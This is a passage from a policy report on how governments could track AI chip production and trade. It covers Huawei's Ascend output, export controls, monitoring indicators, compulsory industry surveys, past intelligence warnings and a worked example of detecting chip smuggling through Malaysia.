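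The spread between these estimates matters only for some decisions. The 910C's peak 16-bit performance is about 80% of the H100's, so even 805,000 910Cs would equal only about 640,000 H100s, a third of the TPU compute that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No estimate puts Huawei near the American companies in total output. But a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 41,000 910Cs if they reach the same utilisation as H100s, so even the lowest estimate would be enough for several such runs at once. Officials therefore don't need a better count to know whether China could train one very large model, but they do need one to know how many Chinese companies could do so or how many users those companies could serve.

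Huawei's plans have become more ambitious since then. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions and scheduled the training version three quarters earlier. Huawei had first planned the 960 for late 2027. The company also admitted that its supply falls short of demand.

An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei more wafers or memory. In the 2025 plan, the 960 had twice the peak performance and twice the HBM of the largest 950 model. If HBM supply limits production, Huawei could make only half as many 960s as it could of that 950 model, and total compute would stay the same. The 960's planned 8-bit peak of 2 quadrillion FLOP/s is about a ninth of Rubin's, though the specifications may have changed when Huawei split the chip.

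Analysts can also check estimates of chip production against data centres, where the chips are installed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so a shortage of good chips is the more likely reason for the gap. However, one site is a poor guide to national output, because Huawei's customers may spread their chips over many smaller sites. An analyst would need to add up the chips at all the large sites to get a lower limit on the number made.

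### Whether export controls hold China back or push it forward

The strongest evidence that the controls work is Huawei's move to a less dense manufacturing process. Before the controls took effect in 2020, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Five years later, it launched the Kirin 9030 on a process about 18% less dense. By Huawei's own account, it was cut off from the tools that let competitors keep shrinking transistors. Richard Yu, who runs its phone business, acknowledged before the Mate 90 launch that the company still faced constraints, as AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) reports. Only the most expensive Mate 90 models have the folded chip. The Pro Max starts at 9,499 yuan and the cheapest model at 5,999, according to Chu (2026) in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Limiting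 the folded chip to expensive models would fit a shortage of good chips, but phone makers often reserve their best chip for those models anyway.

The opposite view is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build what they used to buy. The clearest case in design software is Huawei. A US trade blacklist keeps it from using the leading American tools, so it built its own with SMIC and Chinese universities, and has shipped several generations of phone chips designed with them. Researchers at Peking University have since announced a prototype tool for folded chips. Bernstein analysts, quoted by 凤凰网, think the Kirin 9050 Pro has narrowed Huawei's gap to Apple from about four years to three.

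Neither side can show what would have happened without controls. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2020, so some of the domestic tools would have appeared anyway. But Huawei would have had little reason to buy from SMIC if it could still buy from TSMC, and without Huawei's orders SMIC would have had less opportunity to improve its manufacturing.

The two effects also differ in timing, since the controls cut output at once, while the substitutes take years to develop and are still worse than what they replace. For the supply of AI chips up to 2026, the evidence that controls held production back is much stronger, since Huawei can't meet demand even in China. It is less clear which effect will be larger in the 2030s. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong because the government directed it to. If Hua Hong can make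 these processes work, controls aimed only at SMIC will be less effective, and monitors will have to watch a second company's factories.

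## What a government monitoring programme would follow

A government can't follow AI hardware with a single indicator, because the earliest signs are the least reliable. Researchers may describe a new kind of chip ten years before anyone sells it, and many such chips never reach the market. Customs records are more solid, but they cover chips that a buyer already has. A monitoring programme would therefore keep a few indicators for each stage between the laboratory and the data centre, and tie each one to a decision that officials expect to face:

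| Layer | What to record | Source and frequency | Warning time | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Measured speed, energy use and yield of new kinds of chip or lithography | Conference papers and patents, yearly | 3 to 30 years | Which technologies to test or fund |
| Manufacturing equipment | Deliveries of lithography and wafer-bonding machines | Toolmakers' accounts and customs records, quarterly | 1 to 3 years | Export controls on machines |
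| Factories | New buildings, wafers processed at each node, yield | Company accounts, satellite images and surveys, quarterly | 2 to 4 years for a new building, none for revenue | Whether controls on foreign factories still work |
| Packaging and memory | Packaging capacity, HBM contracts, HBM per chip | Company accounts, analysts' estimates and surveys, quarterly | 5 to 17 months | Whether exports would take supply from domestic buyers |
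| Chip designs | Peak speed in each number format, memory, links, power, die area, price | Datasheets, teardowns and tests, at every launch | Up to 2 years from announcements, none from tests | Limits on TPP and memory bandwidth |
| Deployed systems | Chips sold and imported, utilisation, rents | Sales estimates each quarter, customs records each month | None | Export licences by country, compute thresholds |

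The warning times are rough and come mostly from past cases, such as HBM (3 years) and EUV (more than 30).

Governments tend to overlook the middle rows. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compared 117 policy documents from around the world with a map of the AI supply chain that has 14 layers and 137 elements. The documents covered familiar topics such as language models and investment, but left out materials, design, packaging and networking hardware. A government that tracked only the topics in these documents would have missed the packaging shortage of early 2025.

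Each indicator also needs a threshold that triggers a closer look. Epoch AI estimates that sales of compute grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is 26% a quarter. An alert set at twice that quarterly rate would go off at many large product launches if it were applied to single companies. Broadcom's TPU shipments, for example, doubled in one quarter of 2026.

Officials who react to several false alarms will probably ignore the next alert. Suppose a programme checks 40 indicators four times a year, and each check has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, which gives about three false alarms a year. If officials act only when a second source confirms the alert, and that source wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, they will act on a false alarm about once every three years. This works only if the second source is independent, but many estimates of chip supply draw on the same few leaks and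 earnings calls.

### Open data

Epoch AI's databases show how far a government could get with public information alone. Epoch AI lists the specifications of more than 180 AI chips, mostly from the makers' datasheets, and leaves blanks where it can't find a figure. Sales are harder to establish, because most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, use a different method for each company:

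- For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue from AI chips by estimated prices.
- For Google, they estimate its spending on TPUs from Broadcom's accounts, then divide by the estimated cost of making a TPU plus Broadcom's profit.
- For Amazon, they start from two large data-centre sites, using satellite data and Amazon's own statements.
- For Huawei, they combine other analysts' counts.

Dividing an uncertain revenue by an uncertain price gives an even less certain estimate of chip sales, as AMD's case shows. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD reported $3.24 billion of data-centre revenue but not how much of it came from AI chips. You and colleagues put the share at 25–40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. They estimate that the MI325X, one of the AI chips AMD was selling, cost $10,000–20,000. If all the AI revenue came from that chip, AMD sold between 40,000 and 130,000 of them. The extremes are unlikely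 to occur together, so the realistic range is narrower, but AMD could remove the uncertainty by disclosing how many chips it sold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of who uses the chips, whoever owns them. Some of the estimates from the two databases are:

| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips in use, end of 2025 | 2.5 million chips | 2–3 million |
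| Huawei's sales in 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 450,000–620,000 |
| Compute used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Compute used by Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.58 million H100-equivalents | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Compute used by SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 H100-equivalents | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's range is also wide, even though the company has published its total power capacity, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025.

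Huawei's range is probably too narrow. It allows for some error in the underlying count of about 800,000 chips, but not enough to include the official estimate. The head of BIS put Huawei's maximum at 200,000 chips, which would equal at most about 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below the bottom of the range. But You and colleagues suspect that the official figure covers only chips made entirely in China. If so, both figures could be right, because they count different things.

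Epoch AI's imports database combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A monitor has to follow trade in servers as well as chips, because customs records for chips alone would be a poor guide. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production to cover what it uses, but the country reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside servers, phones and other goods.

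China's true share is probably higher than recorded. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was equivalent to one H100, the total would be about 85% of Huawei's estimated sales for 2025. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to let others track the chips in their military data centres. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI computing clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

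The American central bank already uses a private group's data, and a government would lose little by relying on private trackers for chip specifications. But private groups can't demand unpublished numbers from companies, and they may not update a series when officials need it. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory used in AI chips cover only 2024 and 2025, and the tightest bottleneck has changed since then.

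In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that outside trackers lack the access to data that governments have and may not last. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement schemes that served their own commercial interests. Five years later, SemiAnalysis keeps its most detailed data for paying subscribers, while Epoch AI gives its data away. A government would do well to use both and spend its own money on collecting data that neither can get.

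### Chips and teardowns for sale

Tests of Chinese chips are probably the most useful thing a government could buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, but the comparison uses rated FLOP/s, which may not reflect real performance. The ratings are also uncertain. You et al. found 16-bit peaks from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s for different versions of Huawei's 910B. They found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C, so they assumed it was about twice the 16-bit figure.

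InferenceX has no results for Chinese chips, but its code is public. A government laboratory could buy a few Ascend servers, adapt the tests to them, and measure peak speed, utilisation and energy per token. Adapting the tests may take a while, given how long it took researchers to get a Llama model running on Groq's hardware. With only one server, the laboratory would also have to allow for differences between individual chips.

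Governments can already buy chip teardowns, but the supply isn't secure. China has blacklisted TechInsights, and a government that relied on one such firm could suddenly lose its data series. Paying at least two firms, or training its own staff, would be safer.

Whittlestone and Clark propose that government officials examine what is commercially available and not seek information that an ordinary customer couldn't get. This works well for AI products, their main concern, and for chips on sale, but not for yields or shipments, because no customer can buy those figures.

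### Answers that companies must give

The United States already has the legal power to survey companies for this information. The Office of Technology Evaluation, part of BIS, surveys industries under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and BIS states that the companies it names must respond. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison.

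BIS's *Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment* describes one such survey, which Congress ordered in the defence law for 2021. It covers the design, manufacture and end use of chips. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisations that support the design, production or distribution of chips in the United States must take part. The survey form, BIS's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, marks the answers as business confidential.

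The first report came out in December 2023, nearly three years after the law passed. BIS then turned to the materials and equipment used to make chips. It also began a second compulsory survey, on American companies' use of Chinese chips made with older processes, which BIS says will inform supply chain policy. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. By that definition, these surveys measure the chip industry but don't monitor it.

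A quarterly survey of AI chips could be very short, because four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) buy most of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM. As Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains, two AI chips can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and silicon, so the number of chips alone doesn't reveal which input is scarce. The survey would need to ask each company for:

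1. the logic dies, packages and HBM stacks it received
2. the chips it shipped, by model and country
3. the average price of each model
4. the chips and parts it holds in stock

These answers would replace most of the estimates that You and colleagues have to make. They would also give the share of spending on each chip generation, and BIS could use them to check exporters' certificates about foundry capacity.

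Companies may give misleading answers. A designer that wants an export licence has a reason to overstate its spare capacity, and a $10,000 fine is little deterrent to a company with billions in sales. But officials can check whether the reported numbers are consistent. If a designer reports 100,000 chips with two dies and eight HBM stacks each, it must have received at least 200,000 working dies and 800,000 stacks. Officials can also compare the totals with TSMC's revenue and the memory makers' sales. Forecasts are harder to check, and BIS treats those in its surveys as speculative and uses them only in aggregate statistics.

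An American survey also can't easily obtain ASML's order book or the yields of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Liu and Turobov distinguish between where a company has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but work in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while work in Vietnam accounts for four, including chip packaging and testing. Either link may give a government a company to question, though neither alone gives it control. The United States would therefore need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to collect the same figures and share them. None of these governments can compel SMIC or Huawei to answer.

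### Secret sources and the warning of 2016

Governments have to rely on leaks and intelligence for information on yields and stockpiles in China. American intelligence analysts have assessed foreign computing before. For ODNI (2012), a report from the office that coordinates American intelligence, they worked with computing experts and defence officials to assess foreign supercomputers after two months of research. The group excluded cloud computing and large-scale data analysis, just as researchers were beginning to train neural networks on GPUs, but it did notice how quickly Chinese investment was growing.

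In June 2016, China announced TaihuLight, a supercomputer that did 93 quadrillion operations per second, nearly three times the previous record. Its Chinese processors used a 28-nanometre process, which was already old. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy (DOE) held a two-day meeting of about 60 people. They published the conclusions in December as *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016).

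The participants assessed TaihuLight carefully, noting that it had little memory for its speed but ran real scientific programs well. Chinese teams took three of the six places in that year's final of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, which they had never reached before. An official who looked only at the chip's 28-nanometre process would have underestimated the machine.

Their forecast is harder to judge. Many participants expected China to lead the United States as early as 2020 if nothing changed. A Japanese machine led the public ranking that year. China reportedly had faster machines by 2021 but didn't enter them, and the United States had meanwhile paid for new ones. The forecast may have been about right, or the warning may have helped prevent a Chinese lead.

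Feldman (2017) was sceptical of the warning in *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*. Two-thirds of the participants worked for the government, many of them at agencies that use supercomputers, and the group recommended a surge of government investment in supercomputing. The warning could still be true, but this is a good reason to separate the people who forecast from those who would receive the money. The participants noted that either overestimating or underestimating China's weapons would distort research spending and defence planning.

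They also said they couldn't quantify how likely the consequences were. A monitoring office should give a probability for a named event by a named date, such as a 30% chance that Huawei will sell a folded Ascend chip by the end of 2030. After several years of such forecasts, officials would know how far to trust the office. The office should choose events it can still observe if a country it monitors stops publishing information, as China did with its fastest supercomputers.

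Whittlestone and Clark think ad hoc meetings of experts are generally too slow for AI. The 2016 meeting took place only after China had announced a finished machine. A permanent office might have noticed the processor earlier.

### One alert from first sign to decision

A recent case from the server trade can illustrate how to work through an alert. It concerns where chips went rather than how good they were, but chips' destinations also affect the supply of compute that export controls are meant to limit.

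The first sign of possible smuggling is a mismatch between two countries' customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference is worth checking, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

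Officials would first look for innocent explanations. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that import and export records never match exactly. China records where its imports were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. If Malaysia counts exports as Taiwan does, a server built in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore would appear as an import from Malaysia in China's records but as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can legally sell to China.

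The average price helps to distinguish AI servers from other servers. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000–450,000 each, a price they think only AI servers reach. But the average price rose sharply in 2026, so it is weaker evidence about shipments in 2024 and 2025. Nanos and colleagues call the public trade statistics "infallible", which is far too strong because the statistics need so much interpretation.

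The next step is to estimate whether the amount matters. At $400,000 per server, $3.2 billion would buy 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips if each server holds eight. If they were H100s, they would be almost enough for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. That many chips would be a small share of the world's compute but a large addition for a developer that can't buy them legally.

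Officials would then need evidence beyond customs statistics, which both Juniewicz and Nanos et al. rely on. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the non-profit C4ADS, adds Chinese government records and company data. It identifies purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, and traces the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. Epoch AI uses indictments and press reports to estimate smuggling. A government could go further by asking Malaysia for individual export declarations and requiring exporters to supply serial numbers. Some American policymakers also want to verify where the chips are.

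On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion. BIS exempts qualifying American-owned users if the exporter reports the transaction. The customs gap may have played little part in the decision, since officials also had indictments and their own intelligence.

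The decision took effect almost 11 months after the two-year period that Juniewicz studied. If an office had compared the records every quarter and agreed beforehand to question Malaysia about any gap above $500 million, it could probably have started asking in 2025. Officials will now get licence applications and exporters' reports for these five countries, which gives smugglers more reason to use other countries. The office would therefore have to widen its search.

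The office might first learn of a new chip when its maker claims ten times the usual performance per watt in a datasheet. The office would buy the chip, test it on a specified workload, and estimate what share of spending it could win and how soon. Officials would review the export limit only if the resulting gain in total compute exceeded a level they had set in advance.

### Who would run it, and what to publish

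No existing body seems to have the job of forecasting how AI chips will improve. The EU's 2023 Chips Act requires the European Commission to map the chip industry and watch for early signs of shortages, so the Commission tracks supply more than performance. The American and British AI testing institutes mainly test models. The OECD has published guidance on how governments can assess the compute available to them.

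BIS comes closest, but its November 2026 rule will mainly produce information about where chips go. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a monitoring office inside BIS would need a regular way to reach the people who make the decisions.

Whittlestone and Clark propose that government staff set the goals and keep the core data, while universities and companies do some of the technical work. They also recommend starting with small pilot projects. For AI chips, a survey of the four American designers and a test of one Chinese chip would be sensible pilots, because each would provide data that private trackers can't easily get.

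Companies can design chips to fit just under a public limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. The limit has to be public, since exporters can't obey a rule they don't know. But officials can keep the triggers for a review private and base them on measures the rule leaves out. In 2023, a trigger based on tokens per second for a single user would have flagged the H20, which beats the H100 on that measure.

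Publishing the findings could help rivals. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this with so few companies. If a government published the combined sales of the four designers, Nvidia could subtract its own and learn what the other three had sold in total. Waiting a year before publishing would make the figures less useful to competitors. Findings about Chinese factories are more sensitive, because a factory that learns how outsiders detect a new process can try to hide the evidence.

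Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, however. Outside analysts could question the official estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips, and suggest what it might have left out, only because an official had stated it publicly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish estimates of Chinese output as ranges, define clearly what they count, and keep the sources secret.
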